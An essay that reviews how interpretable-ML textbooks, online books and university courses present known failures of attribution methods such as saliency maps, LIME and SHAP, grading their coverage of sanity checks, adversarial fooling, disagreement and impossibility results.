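Molnar compares attribution methods on his own pictures and concludes that "we just do not know" which of them shows what the network used. The network classified a photograph of a dog next to a copy of his book as a greyhound, with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. For a bowl of ramen, SmoothGrad highlighted the area around the chopsticks and ingredients such as the eggs and meat, while Grad-CAM highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl.

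That is an honest demonstration of the disagreement problem, which is why this family is graded as a caveat instead of absent. It doesn't count as an explained result because Molnar doesn't say why correct calculations can conflict or how often they do. It also undercuts the box, because he compared three methods and could not validate any of them.

Molnar says that Grad-CAM's map of the dog picture "makes no sense at all". But Grad-CAM is one of the two methods he reports as passing the sanity checks, and a network can rely on something a person would ignore. He partly qualifies this judgment afterwards by saying that we can only reject explanations that obviously make no sense, and that even then we can't be very confident.

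In both the March 2022 and March 2025 editions, Molnar ends the discussion by calling the situation unsatisfactory and saying that we have to wait for more research. He asks researchers to stop inventing saliency methods and examine how to evaluate them. That was a reasonable ending in 2022, but by March 2025 some of the research he was waiting for had been published, including Binder and colleagues' analysis of the randomisation test and Hedström and colleagues' attempt to repair the test.

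### SHAP

Molnar revised the SHAP chapter much more. The most useful change concerns TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. In the second edition, Molnar wrote that TreeSHAP solves the problem of unrealistic records because it uses conditional values, which draw a missing feature only from people who match on the known features. In the third edition, Molnar distinguishes two versions of TreeSHAP. The "path-dependent" version comes close to using conditional values. The "interventional" version, which is now the one in the Python software, computes classic Shapley values by filling in missing features from the data at large.

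The correction matters because a bank analyst who read the second edition could have chosen TreeSHAP to avoid evaluating the model on unrealistic cases, such as twenty-year-olds with a pensioner's debts. The current software would evaluate the model on such cases anyway.

The third edition's list of limitations is slightly out of date. In the warning about dependent features, Molnar names KernelSHAP, although he says earlier in the chapter that the Python package no longer uses it. He adds that most permutation-based methods share the problem, but he doesn't name interventional TreeSHAP, so someone who uses only TreeSHAP could easily think the warning doesn't apply to it.

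He also adds a box on the opposite problem, that conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model never uses. With the discussion around it, the box explains the choice between marginal and conditional values well. He said in the second edition that it was "necessary" to sample from the marginal distribution, but in the third he says the two kinds of sampling answer different questions, which is better.

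Both editions cite Slack and colleagues last in the list of limitations, in nearly the same words. Molnar says that someone can create misleading interpretations with SHAP to hide biases. He says this isn't a problem for the data scientist who makes the explanations, and would even be an advantage for an "evil" one. But he adds that people who receive an explanation can't be sure it's truthful.

Molnar tells readers who should worry, which is more than most one-line caveats do, and his distinction resembles the one Bordt and colleagues later drew between cooperative and adversarial settings. But he doesn't explain how the trick works. Three items earlier in the same list, he explains that SHAP can put too much weight on unlikely data points. He would only have to add that a dishonest developer can make the model behave differently on those points. This would also have shown why he is too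 quick to reassure honest data scientists, who don't know how the model behaves on those points either.

Another new part of the chapter explains the permutation method, which estimates Shapley values by adding the features one at a time in a random order and then going through that order backwards. Molnar notes that the package uses ten random orders by default. He considers it an advantage that the estimates always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

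Estimated Shapley values can add up to the right total and still be inaccurate. Ana's prediction is 30 points below average. If the software adds income first and debt second, it attributes −10 to income and −20 to debt. The exact Shapley values are −18 and −12, which also total −30. Any single order gives the right total, because each step begins where the previous one ended. With only two features, averaging an order and its reverse gives the exact values, but with twenty features, ten random orders are a tiny sample. An organisation that judges its explanations by completeness, like the lender that Bhatt and colleagues described, would not notice the error.

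### LIME

Molnar's basic explanation of LIME has hardly changed since the first edition. That edition's chapter, *Local Surrogate (LIME)*, describes the method as building a new dataset from "permuted" samples. The third edition's *LIME* uses the more accurate word "perturbed", but the surrounding sentences are almost the same.

Molnar is harder on LIME than on SHAP. He calls the choice of neighbourhood its biggest problem and recommends using the method only with great care. He also notes that, for tabular data, LIME samples around the centre of the training data rather than around the person whose prediction it explains. For an applicant with an unusually high income, most of the samples would be ordinary applicants who look nothing like that person, so the explanation would be local only because of how LIME weights the samples.

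Molnar's next big complaint is instability, a term he uses for two findings that need different remedies. Researchers using simulated data found that two very similar points could get very different explanations. Molnar also found that LIME gave different explanations for the same point when he repeated the sampling. Drawing more samples helps with the second problem, because the variation comes from chance. It may not help with the first, because the model may really behave differently at the two points, or the fitted line may describe both poorly.

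The caveat about hidden bias is the last limitation here too. The mechanism behind it is also explained nearby, in a paragraph about how LIME ignores correlations between features and so creates unlikely data points. Molnar lists as a strength that the fidelity measure, which scores how well the simple model matches the black box near the chosen point, gives a good idea of how reliable the explanation is. This needs a qualification that he doesn't give, because LIME computes the score on its altered copies. Slack and colleagues' disguised model applies its innocent rule to those copies, so the simple model can match it very well and still misdescribe how it treats real people. High fidelity would then make the misleading explanation look more trustworthy.

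Verena Haunschmid wrote the section on images, which Molnar added in August 2018, two months before the sanity checks appeared. It uses LIME to explain why a network identified a bowl of bread as "bagel" with a probability of 77%. In the third edition, Haunschmid still calls both the prediction and the explanation "very reasonable", although the prediction is wrong. LIME isn't one of the methods that failed the sanity checks, and the explanation may be good. But a student who reads this chapter before the one on saliency learns to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible, and then has to unlearn that habit.

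Molnar concludes that LIME is promising but still in development, and that many problems need solving before anyone can apply it safely. The third edition came out nine years after LIME. Molnar still teaches the method, which fits his argument against "explainability perfectionism" in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*.

### The theorems and the bibliography

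The third edition's bibliography lists the 2024 journal version of the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, as well as Flora and colleagues' measurements of disagreement. Molnar cites neither in the overview or in the chapters on saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. He presumably cites both in another chapter, since bibliographies of this kind normally include only works cited in the text. Still, a reader who turns to the SHAP chapter to learn about SHAP's problems won't find the theorem there.

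The bibliography omits Krishna and colleagues, who named the disagreement problem. It also omits the theorem on recourse and robustness, which is by a different Fokkema from the one listed. The name appears twice, both times for Marjolein Fokkema, who wrote a software package for fitting rules.

Oddly, the third edition does teach a good remedy for the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. One of its new chapters covers ceteris paribus plots, which show how a prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. In the example of the two banks, income gets the same SHAP score at both, although a small raise would help the applicant at one and hurt at the other. A ceteris paribus plot would show this difference, because the curve rises at the applicant's income for the first bank and falls for the second. For one feature at a time, this is the direct test that Bilodeau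 and colleagues recommend.

In *Methods Overview*, new in the third edition, Molnar writes that ceteris paribus plots and counterfactual explanations can be very useful for justifying a prediction because they faithfully reflect what the model outputs. He says LIME and SHAP may be less suitable when the stakes are high, since they add another layer of estimation on top of the model. This is the most important advice on attribution that the third edition adds.

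The reason he gives is incomplete, though. It suggests that SHAP's problem is estimation error, which more computing power would reduce, but in the example of the two banks, the SHAP scores are exact and still identical. The reader needs the theorem, or at least the example behind it, to see how that can happen.

The overview also introduces the Rashomon effect, named after the 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a murder. Several models can predict about equally well but have different interpretations, so it's unclear which one to interpret. Molnar raises this problem for models that people read directly to learn about the world, but it applies just as much to SHAP scores for a black box. The bank whose model switches from annual to monthly salary when it retrains has the same problem. Caraker and colleagues based their theorem on the Rashomon effect a year later.

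### The separate SHAP book

Molnar gives the limits of SHAP more room in a separate book, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, than in the main one. It has a chapter called "The Correlation Problem" and another called "Limitations of SHAP". The correlation chapter is in the middle of the book, between feature interactions and a random forest example. The limitations chapter comes after the last worked examples, on images and language models.

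The main book's SHAP chapter covers dependent features in its explanation of KernelSHAP and again in its list of limitations, but not in a separate section. The SHAP book has a whole chapter on the problem, which comes while readers are still learning to use the method and before they try it on a random forest. The general limitations are in their usual place, after the material on tables, images and text.

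The introduction to Molnar (2025) has a section on the limitations of inherently interpretable models, followed by one called "Model-agnostic interpretation is the answer". He is more even-handed in the main book's overview, where he says that models which are interpretable by design often provide faithful explanations of their predictions.

Molnar has also supervised students at LMU Munich who wrote about such limits, including Gruber and Kopper in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*.

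### How the book corrects its mistakes

From the first edition on, Molnar used a dataset on cervical cancer risk factors as one of his main examples. In the changelog for the second edition, he reports an error in the logistic regression chapter, which he corrected. The model predicted the class "Healthy", but he had interpreted it as predicting "Cancer", so the weights had the wrong sign.

In the changelog for the third edition, Molnar reports a wider problem with the same data. He had coded the outcome wrongly, "so all interpretations were reversed". He replaced the dataset with penguin measurements, which he considers more accessible and less sensitive, instead of switching the labels back.

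Such an error reverses the sign of each feature's Shapley value. If f is the probability of cancer, the probability of being healthy is 1 − f, and each feature's Shapley value for 1 − f is the negative of its value for f. Likewise, if the bank's software explained the probability of refusal, Ana's score for income would be +18 instead of −18, and her score for debt would be +12 instead of −12.

The usual chart of SHAP feature importance would not change at all. It averages the absolute values of the scores over everyone in the data:

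Iⱼ = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾|

Here φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the score of feature j for person i, and n is the number of people. A reversed label therefore leaves the ranking of features intact but reverses every statement about direction. A reader of the second edition could have studied a plot of cancer risk against years on hormonal contraceptives and found a plausible explanation for an effect in the wrong direction.

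This episode shows that a plausible explanation offers little protection against error, though it would be unfair to blame SHAP, which explained the model it was given. The book has many technically trained readers, yet the 2022 correction fixed only one chapter, and the reversed interpretations elsewhere remained until 2025.

To his credit, Molnar records the error plainly, but he does so in the changelog, where few readers will look. On the home page, under what's new in the third edition, he says only that he replaced the cancer data with the more accessible penguin data, and he refers readers to the changelog for small fixes. Someone who learned from the second edition that a certain factor raises the risk of cancer would not discover from this that the book had the direction of the effect backwards.

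The replacement introduced a smaller mistake of the same kind. In the SHAP chapter, Molnar says he trained a random forest to predict the sex of penguins, but he describes the first explanation as showing why a penguin is probably an Adelie, which is a species. He says that body mass changes the probability of "Adelie" by 25 percentage points on average, but in the next plot the same model output is the probability of "female", which body mass lowers. In the LIME chapter, he describes the same data consistently, and heavier penguins with longer bills are less likely to be female.

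The saliency chapter also contains an incomplete correction. In the second edition, Molnar wrote that the image network could distinguish more than 20,000 classes. The third edition gives the correct number, 1,000, but keeps the joke in the next paragraph that his book "was not one of the 20k classes".

An error in the arithmetic matters more, because it undermines the chapter's explanation of why gradients fail. Molnar describes a layer that multiplies each of two inputs by −1, adds 1 and applies a ReLU. He says that the output equals the sum of the inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. But for inputs of 0.3 and 0.4, the layer he describes gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, not 0.7, and for two inputs of 1 it gives 0, not 1. Subtracting the layer's output from 1 produces the behaviour he describes, so he seems to have left out that final step.

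His conclusion still holds, because the output is flat once the sum exceeds 1 and the gradient there is zero. But a student who checks the example by hand will get stuck on the mistake, which is in both editions. In the third, Molnar added a remark that the output stays at 1 because the weights are negative, but the layer never outputs 1.

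## How do other books present the same results?

Chapter 5 of Thampi's *Interpretable AI* (2022), a programming book from Manning, is called *Saliency mapping*, and one of its goals is for readers to learn how to perform sanity checks on saliency maps. Molnar doesn't set this task, and never mentions that the main check replaces trained weights with random ones, which readers must know to perform it. Thampi's chapter has separate sections on the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and the last one before the summary is called "Which attribution method should I use?" None of the headings mentions the checks, so it is unclear from them whether Thampi's answer takes the results into account.

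### A failed test in a list of drawbacks

In *Explainability for Image Data*, a chapter of O'Reilly's *Explainable AI for Practitioners* (2022), Munn and Pitman introduce each method with its pros and cons. The only con they list for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM is that "some evidence suggests" they fail the sanity checks, with a footnote to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They present this as a caveat, saying that one test randomises the model's parameters and the other the data, but not how either works. They then explain how both methods work and give code for running them, without returning to the tests. Their wording was too mild for 2022, because Nie and colleagues had proved four years earlier, for simple networks, that Guided Backpropagation roughly reproduces its input.

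Munn and Pitman are much harder on Grad-CAM, and here they explain the mechanism. In the network VGG-16, Grad-CAM's map has only 7 × 7 cells, which the software stretches over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Smoothing then hides the blocks, and the map may highlight pixels that had no influence. Munn and Pitman present Guided Grad-CAM as an improvement, but it failed the sanity checks that Grad-CAM passed. The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM's map comes from Guided Backpropagation, which would produce much the same detail for a different class.

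The chapter's other judgments rest mostly on how the maps look. For a picture of a goldfinch, Munn and Pitman prefer a variant of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred copy of the image, because its map picks out the bird better. A paper they cite in a footnote warns against relying on visual assessment alone. When another variant gives an unconvincing map, Munn and Pitman suggest that the model may need more training or more data, or that the method may not suit the task. Looking at the map can't show which explanation is right. Even a correct map will look unconvincing if the network relies on the branch behind the bird.

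Their LIME example has the same problem. A network classifies photos of diseased leaves on a plain background with 99.8% accuracy, and LIME highlights the background. Munn and Pitman think the network is very unlikely to be using the background, because it is the same in every picture. They may be right to blame LIME, since greying out regions makes the network classify a new image, as they explain. But if someone photographed each disease in a separate session, the lighting could differ slightly between diseases, and a network could use that difference. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the text classifier that relied on message headers was also very accurate. Running the network on the images with the leaf blanked out would test this directly.

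Other books handle baselines better. Munn and Pitman show that Integrated Gradients gives quite different maps of a white cockatoo with a white baseline and a black one. White plumage scores zero against a white baseline because the two don't differ. Munn and Pitman suggest that a baseline can represent the normal state, such as an empty template for a model that classifies forms. The map then has a clear meaning, because it shows what distinguishes the form from a blank one.

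Their numerical check is less informative. They tell readers to add more steps to the calculation if the scores miss the completeness total by more than 0.05. This catches arithmetic errors, but a network with random weights could also pass the check.

### What the revised editions added

Hall and Gill published *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, a short guide for analysts, in April 2018 and revised it in August 2019. Both worked for H2O.ai, a company that sells explanation software and produced the guide with O'Reilly. In its description of the second edition, O'Reilly advertises "new, exact model explanation techniques", new figures, and less emphasis on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The footnotes show that some of the warnings are also new. Hall and Gill (2019) cite a January 2019 paper on "fairwashing", the use of explanations to make a biased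 model look fair, and a June 2019 paper for the point that explanations alone don't justify trust, so neither citation can have been in the first edition.

Hall and Gill give fairwashing one sentence, as a caveat. Slack and colleagues posted their attack three months after the revision, so Hall and Gill could not have covered it.

Hall and Gill give far more space to the "multiplicity of good models", a problem the statistician Leo Breiman named in 2001. They draw a linear model's error as a bowl with one lowest point. If a bank retrains that model on slightly different data, the weights on a customer's income and interest rate barely change. The error of a more complex model looks like a landscape with many valleys of similar depth. Retraining can move the model to a different valley, where it weighs income and interest rate differently and so gets a different explanation. Hall and Gill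 recommend constrained, readable models, which are less likely to change when the data do. This material could serve as a central lesson, and it covers the problem that Caraker and colleagues formalized as a theorem in 2026.

Two of Hall and Gill's remarks are bad advice, though. They say that Shapley values often account for variation among similar models, but SHAP varies the inputs to one model, so it doesn't measure variation across the others that training could have produced. They also suggest taking advantage of the multiplicity by looking for a model with the desired accuracy, fairness and explanations. Choosing a model for its explanations may change only the explanations, as with the bank that replaces age with years of work and still refuses the same people, whereas choosing a fairer model can change who gets a loan.

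The guide also has a section on testing explanations, which few introductions offered in 2019. The first test is to train a model on random data and check that no input gets a strong weight and no explanation looks compelling. This resembles the label-shuffling test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. But a flexible model can memorise noise, as the networks in that paper did. It then relies on its inputs, so a correct explanation would show strong weights. The test only works if the analyst first confirms that the model has learned nothing.

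Another of Hall and Gill's tests is to start from a trusted linear model, make it more complex in small steps, and note where the explanations depart from the accepted ones. A departure may only mean that the new model captures something the old one did not. Their third and most useful test is to change an input slightly, explain it again, and look for large changes in the explanation. This tests stability directly, unlike Molnar's advice to compare several methods.

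Hall and Gill are less careful about plausibility. In six consecutive entries, on techniques including LIME and Shapley values, they say that an explanation increases trust when it fits human domain knowledge and reasonable expectations. That is fair if the analyst knows the explanation describes the model correctly. Otherwise it favors explanations that match what people expect, which is how a disguised model gets past an auditor. The only drawback they list for Shapley values is computation time.

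Hall and Gill wrote their rule for conflicting explanations before Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Hall and Gill recommend using LIME for the local trend of each feature and Shapley values for the size of its contribution, which correctly treats the two as measures of different things. But they also say that a simple model fitted to a black box is probably unsuitable if its explanations don't match those of a more direct technique. In the earlier example of the second bank, income had a slope of +0.5 and a SHAP score of −5, and both were right. An analyst who applied the rule there would discard the slope, which Ana needs to predict what a raise would do.

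Hall returned to these problems with Curtis and Pandey in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023). Its headings include "Stubborn Difficulties of Post Hoc Explanation in Practice", "Problems with Shapley values" and "The Robustness of Post Hoc Explanations". In the opening of the second chapter, *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, they say that using readable models and post hoc explanations together can overcome many of the pitfalls. They are more direct about images in *Explaining a PyTorch Image Classifier*, where they call readable deep learning models "the best hope for truly explainable results". In 2019, Hall and Gill had already recommended more readable models for high-stakes uses.

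In the first edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* (2021), Masís warns that SHAP's KernelExplainer replaces missing values with random ones, "which can put too much weight on unlikely observations". Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness. Masís also says that LIME's neighbourhood is tricky to tune.

In the same passage, Masís mistakenly says that SHAP values violate the dummy property, the rule that a feature which adds nothing gets zero. That is true of conditional SHAP values, but KernelExplainer replaces missing features with random values. Changing a column the model doesn't use can't change the prediction, so that column gets zero apart from sampling error.

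Masís reorganised the chapters for the second edition, published in 2023. The chapter on SHAP and LIME, *Local Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods*, now follows one chapter on methods for describing whole models instead of two. Packt's summaries list a chapter on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, which appears to have replaced the other one. It covers attention, Integrated Gradients and an interactive tool for exploring language models.

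The summaries are too short to show whether Masís also added tests of the older methods. One chapter covers adversarial attacks, but it focuses on making a face-mask detector misclassify an image rather than on fooling an explanation method.

### Academic and online texts

Biecek and Burzykowski use a fixed format in *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021). According to a reviewer quoted by the publisher, each chapter covers the intuition, the method, an example, the pros and cons, and code. This format makes it hard to leave out a method's limitations, but readers reach them only after seeing the method work. It is also better for explaining problems with a single method than conflicts between methods. The book does have a summary chapter on explaining single predictions, with a section on correlated variables.

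Other texts introduce the tests even later. *Understanding post hoc explainability*, part of a Packt book on anomaly detection, describes assessing the quality of explanations as "crucial", but the measures for doing so don't come until chapter 9, after a worked example with LIME.

Hegazy's *Deep Learning Interpretability*, an undated chapter of an online book, gives a fuller account of the sanity checks. In a warning headed "Sharp ≠ Faithful", he says that Guided Backpropagation maps look nearly identical for a trained network and a random one. He concludes that the method responds to the network's architecture and not to what the network has learned, and that a map's sharpness is not evidence that it is faithful. This counts as an explained result because a reader could repeat it to a colleague.

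Hegazy chose the comparison that the bug in the original code distorted. A fully random network should not give nearly the same map. He also says the method "passes no sanity check", but it passes the test of shifting every input by a constant.

Earlier in the chapter, Hegazy distinguishes sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed, from attribution, which is the pixel's share of the output. This distinction would help readers understand why correct methods disagree. But he wrongly presents the sanity checks as having exposed confusion between the two. The plain gradient measures only sensitivity, yet it passed them. He then recommends Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) for attribution, in a version that favours positive contributions in the lower layers. His list of LRP's limitations omits the finding by Sixt and colleagues that versions which pass on *only*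 positive contributions give nearly the same map for every class. His version is milder, but readers should know that favouring positive contributions more strongly risks this problem.

*Explainability*, a chapter of an online textbook from Carnegie Mellon, notes that even if every attribution were correct, an explanation could show that a model uses age, with thresholds at 24 and 40, without showing why those thresholds are right.

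### A textbook that tests the tests

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the Tübingen textbook that requires every method to pass the sanity checks, discusses at length how to evaluate explanations. It begins with a removal test, which resembles the blurring test but erases the highest-scoring pixels and compares the fall in accuracy with the fall from erasing random pixels. If a method has found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall faster when those pixels are erased.

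Surprisingly, after enough erasing, most methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. The authors explain that replacing pixels with grey or black can add information as well as remove it. When researchers blanked out scattered patches of a photograph of a flatworm, a ResNet-50 network classified it as a crossword puzzle. Random erasing produces many such patterns, so it can confuse the network more than erasing one connected region does. The authors still call the removal test one of the best available, but their example shows students that its scores can be misleading.

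They then ask whether explanations that do well on such tests help people. The section is called "Soundness is Not The End of the Story", where soundness means that an explanation correctly identifies the causes of a prediction. It centres on a study in which people saw images with a model's predictions and explanations, and then had to predict the model's output on new images. The score after K training examples is

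Utility-K = P(correct with explanations) / P(correct without explanations).

If people guess the model's output 60% of the time without explanations and 75% of the time with them, the score is 1.25.

The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves, perhaps by their backgrounds. A control group saw maps unrelated to the model, as a placebo, because people may try harder when given any map at all. Every attribution method beat the control. In the second task, people learned to tell leaf species apart by seeing which parts of the image a network used, and SmoothGrad helped consistently. In the third, people had to predict when a network would misclassify ordinary photographs, and no method helped.

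Scores from automatic soundness tests predicted these results poorly. For the huskies and the leaves, methods with higher soundness scores tended to help people less. SmoothGrad had also done badly in the removal test. The authors conclude that automatic tests can't replace tests with people, and they tell readers to evaluate an explanation by its purpose. This makes the result a central lesson, though it belongs to none of the four families.

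They overstate the positive results a little when they say that SmoothGrad does a great job for the study's goals, since it failed the third task along with every other method. They are also very strict about debugging, saying they have yet to see explanations used successfully for it. The classifier that relied on message headers looks like a counterexample, unless success requires fixing the model as well as finding the fault.

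The textbook also reports a survey in which 17 of 26 practitioners wanted the software to choose the explanation method for them. The results on disagreement suggest that the software can't do this unless the user first specifies the question to answer.

### The grades

In the table, "unread" means that a grade would have to be based on only a contents list or an excerpt, so it is not a criticism of the book. "No grade" means that the result was published after the book, or that the graded pages don't teach the methods the result is about.

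| Text | Sanity checks | Adversarial fooling | Disagreement | Impossibility theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Gill (2019) | No grade | Caveat, from an earlier result | No grade | No grade |
| Masís (2021) | Unread | Unread | No grade | No grade |
| Biecek and Burzykowski (2021) | Unread | Unread | No grade | No grade |
| Munn and Pitman (2022) | Caveat, in a list of cons | Unread | Caveat, by example only | Unread |
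| *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) | At least a caveat | Unread | Unread | Unread |
| Hegazy (undated) | Explained result, in a warning | Unread | Unread | Unread |
| Thampi (2022); Masís (2023); Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023) | Unread | Unread | Unread | Unread |

The grades measure how much a reader learns about a result, not whether the account is accurate. Hegazy gets a higher grade than Munn and Pitman on the sanity checks, even though he mistakenly claims that a fully random network gives nearly the same map. Munn and Pitman include only a one-line caveat, but they don't make that mistake.

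## Where are the failures the main lesson?

In the summer of 2019, the statistics department at LMU Munich ran a student seminar on what goes wrong with interpretation methods. The seminar led to an open book, *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, which, unlike a typical textbook, gives more space to the methods' problems than to the methods themselves. Renkl's *Introduction* outlines four short chapters that introduce methods and nine that examine particular difficulties, such as correlated features.

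Two of the nine chapters deal with feature attribution. One examines how the choice of neighbourhood affects LIME on tabular data, and the other examines how the sampling step makes LIME's weights unstable. No chapter covers SHAP or saliency maps.

The preface lists four situations in which the methods may fail: the model uses interactions between features, features correlate strongly, the model misses the causal relationships, or the user chooses the wrong settings. Renkl is less careful about causes and writes that interpretation methods "ensure causal relationships". One of Renkl's own examples shows that they can't. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a model trained on patient records learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A correct attribution would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, because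 the model uses it that way. A reader would need to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to see that asthma itself isn't protective.

Renkl also rejects a return to simpler models, because it would exclude more accurate ones in advance. In LMU Munich's current lecture unit *Pitfalls and Best Practices*, the lecturers instead tell students to start with simple, readable models and try more complex ones only if those perform too poorly. The unit draws on a paper about general pitfalls that Molnar, who supervised Renkl, wrote with colleagues. Several of those colleagues also wrote the lectures, which Casalicchio, Bischl and colleagues (2025) publish free as *Lecture Materials on Interpretable Machine Learning*.

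One example in the unit needs no attribution method. Five features have the same effect on an outcome, and two of them are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Lasso, a linear regression that drops unneeded features, gives one of the pair a weight of zero and the other a weight about one and a half times its true effect. Ridge regression, which shrinks weights without dropping any features, gives the two similar weights. Both models are readable, but they describe the same data differently, like the bank's two models with annual and monthly salary.

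### Six ways for LIME to go wrong

In LMU Munich's *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, the unit on pitfalls comes fourth, after the method and its examples. It describes six groups of pitfalls and offers remedies for three.

| Group | What goes wrong | Remedy on the slides |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | LIME ignores correlations and creates unlikely records | Sample realistic records nearby, or use the training data |
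| Locality | The explanation depends on the width of the neighbourhood | Gower distance, which needs no width |
| Scope | Features that matter everywhere hide those that matter nearby | Sample around the nearest case from the other class |
| Faithfulness | Short explanations may fit the model badly | None |
| Surrogate model | A developer can hide bias, and similar people can get different explanations | None |
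| Superpixels | Cutting an image into different patches changes the explanation | None |

The remedies for sampling problems work least well where people need them most. Realistic records are hard to generate when a table has many columns of different types, and the training data help only if they contain enough people like the applicant, which they don't when the applicant is unusual.

For locality, the lecturers give the formula for the weights, exp(−d²/σ²), where d is a record's distance from the input and σ is the width. A record at distance 2 gets a weight of 0.02 if the width is 1, and 0.64 if it is 3. With Gower distance, faraway records always get some weight, so the explanation moves closer to describing the whole model.

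The remedy for scope comes from a 2018 paper by Laugel and colleagues. In a decision tree, the first split affects everyone, while the last splits affect only a few people. If LIME samples from all over the data, the first split can hide the effects of the later ones, even with a narrow width. Laugel and colleagues instead find the nearest case in the other class and sample around it. For Ana, this would be the most similar applicant whom the bank approved. The result describes the boundary she would have to cross, which helps with recourse, but it doesn't explain why her own score is so low.

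The slide on faithfulness uses credit data. A random forest gives one customer a probability of 0.143. A linear surrogate with three features (age, checking account and duration) gives the same customer 0.283, almost twice as much. A surrogate with a separate curve for each of nine features gives 0.148, but the reader has nine curves to study. The lecturers treat this trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity as having no solution.

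The gap of 0.14 shows that the short explanation fits this customer badly, but not which part of it is wrong. A surrogate that added 0.14 to every prediction would have the same gap but the right slopes, which are what LIME reports. A surrogate could also predict 0.143 exactly and have all its slopes wrong. Still, printing the two predictions side by side would be a useful warning and easy to add. A loan officer who saw 0.143 beside 0.283 would have a reason to ask for more than three features.

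The lecturers explain in three steps how a developer can hide bias, and say that unrealistic samples make this possible. In their example, a lender relies on features correlated with gender, such as the length of parental leave, but uses a different model without those features to answer LIME's queries. This is an explained result on the four-step scale, since students learn how the trick works but not how to guard against it. The slide cites Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja but omits the defence their paper proposes.

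The lecturers illustrate instability by comparing two tasks. Similar points get similar weights when the model is a logistic regression, but different weights when it is a random forest that has learned a circular boundary. They suggest that random sampling can cause this, but the weights could also differ because a circular boundary changes direction from place to place.

### A student teaches the sanity checks

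The University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was a master's-level course for at most 20 students. Each student had a week to prepare a ten-minute talk on an assigned paper. The talk counted for 10% of the mark, and students who weren't presenting in a given week had to submit a question about each paper.

One student presented *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, covering both randomisation tests and its similarity measures. The student praised the paper as quantitative, seminal and easy to replicate, but criticised it for testing only images and a few kinds of network. Both criticisms are reasonable, but stronger ones were available by then. Binder and colleagues had pointed out that an explanation made of random dots would get a top score.

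The lecturers covered the paper again in slides for the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They drew three lessons: some maps hardly change when the weights are random, some hardly change when the labels are random, and looking at a map is not enough to judge it. They also said that only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM seem to pass, which is slightly unfair to Integrated Gradients.

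Their own lecture on attribution had taught almost the opposite of the third lesson. In the University of Cambridge slides on SHAP and saliency maps, the lecturers complain that plain gradient maps aren't sharp enough and present SmoothGrad's cleaner maps as an improvement. One SHAP slide is headed "One framework to rule them all", and none of the SHAP slides includes a negative result. The lecturers also define Shapley values by comparing models trained with and without a feature, although SHAP normally explains a single trained model without retraining it.

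*Practical #1* (Jamnik, Shams and Espinosa Zarlenga, 2025) asks students to use SHAP and saliency maps to debug a network that is "very good at hiding its flaws". The flaws are in the network, so the practical session doesn't reproduce a failure of the methods either.

In the University of Cambridge's course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, students can reproduce a failure in the mini-project, which is worth 70% of the mark and requires them to reimplement and extend a paper. One of the 24 papers on the 2025–26 list, by Dombrowski and colleagues, shows how to manipulate a saliency map through tiny changes to the image. A student who picks it will learn about that failure thoroughly, but other students may never encounter it.

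The 2026–27 description of the University of Cambridge's course *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* no longer includes the talks. It adds lectures, a third practical and material on the internal workings of language models. An earlier objective was to identify the uses and limitations of saliency methods, and the new one is to implement and evaluate them. Evaluation could well include the sanity checks, but the lecturers would now have to add them themselves.

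### A week of pitfalls at Harvard

Lakkaraju co-authored both the attack on LIME and SHAP and the study that named the disagreement problem. Her graduate course, Harvard University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduces attribution methods in week 4 and spends week 5 on "Pitfalls, Challenges, and Evaluation of Feature Attributions". The main readings for week 5 include the attack, the sanity checks and the paper by Dombrowski and colleagues. Students therefore read the original papers a week after learning the methods, before they have had much time to start trusting those methods.

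The disagreement study is only an additional reading, even though Lakkaraju helped write it. Han and colleagues' explanation of why methods disagree comes four weeks later, among the readings on theory. A student who does only the required reading would get the explanation of the disagreement without the measurements.

*Explainable Machine Learning*, Lakkaraju's undated slide deck on the website of another Harvard course, has about twenty slides on limitations, including nine on her own attack and four on the sanity checks. The slides on the attack are the most useful, because she explains how to train the hidden switch by labeling real records as real and altered copies as fake, unless a copy closely resembles a real record. Without that exception, the switch would learn to reject near-copies of real people and would misjudge some real people too.

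Her account of the sanity checks is less balanced. She shows three methods (gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM) and adds that randomising the labels "also didn't impact explanations". She doesn't mention that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, so students could easily conclude that saliency maps in general fail. But she does advise them to build a readable model if one is accurate enough, and to use post hoc explanations only otherwise.

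Another Harvard course assigned even more of this literature. All six readings for IACS's *Practicum 3* are about explanations that fail or mislead. They include the sanity checks, the constant-shift test by Kindermans and colleagues, and the attack on LIME and SHAP.

### Courses where students hear about the failure

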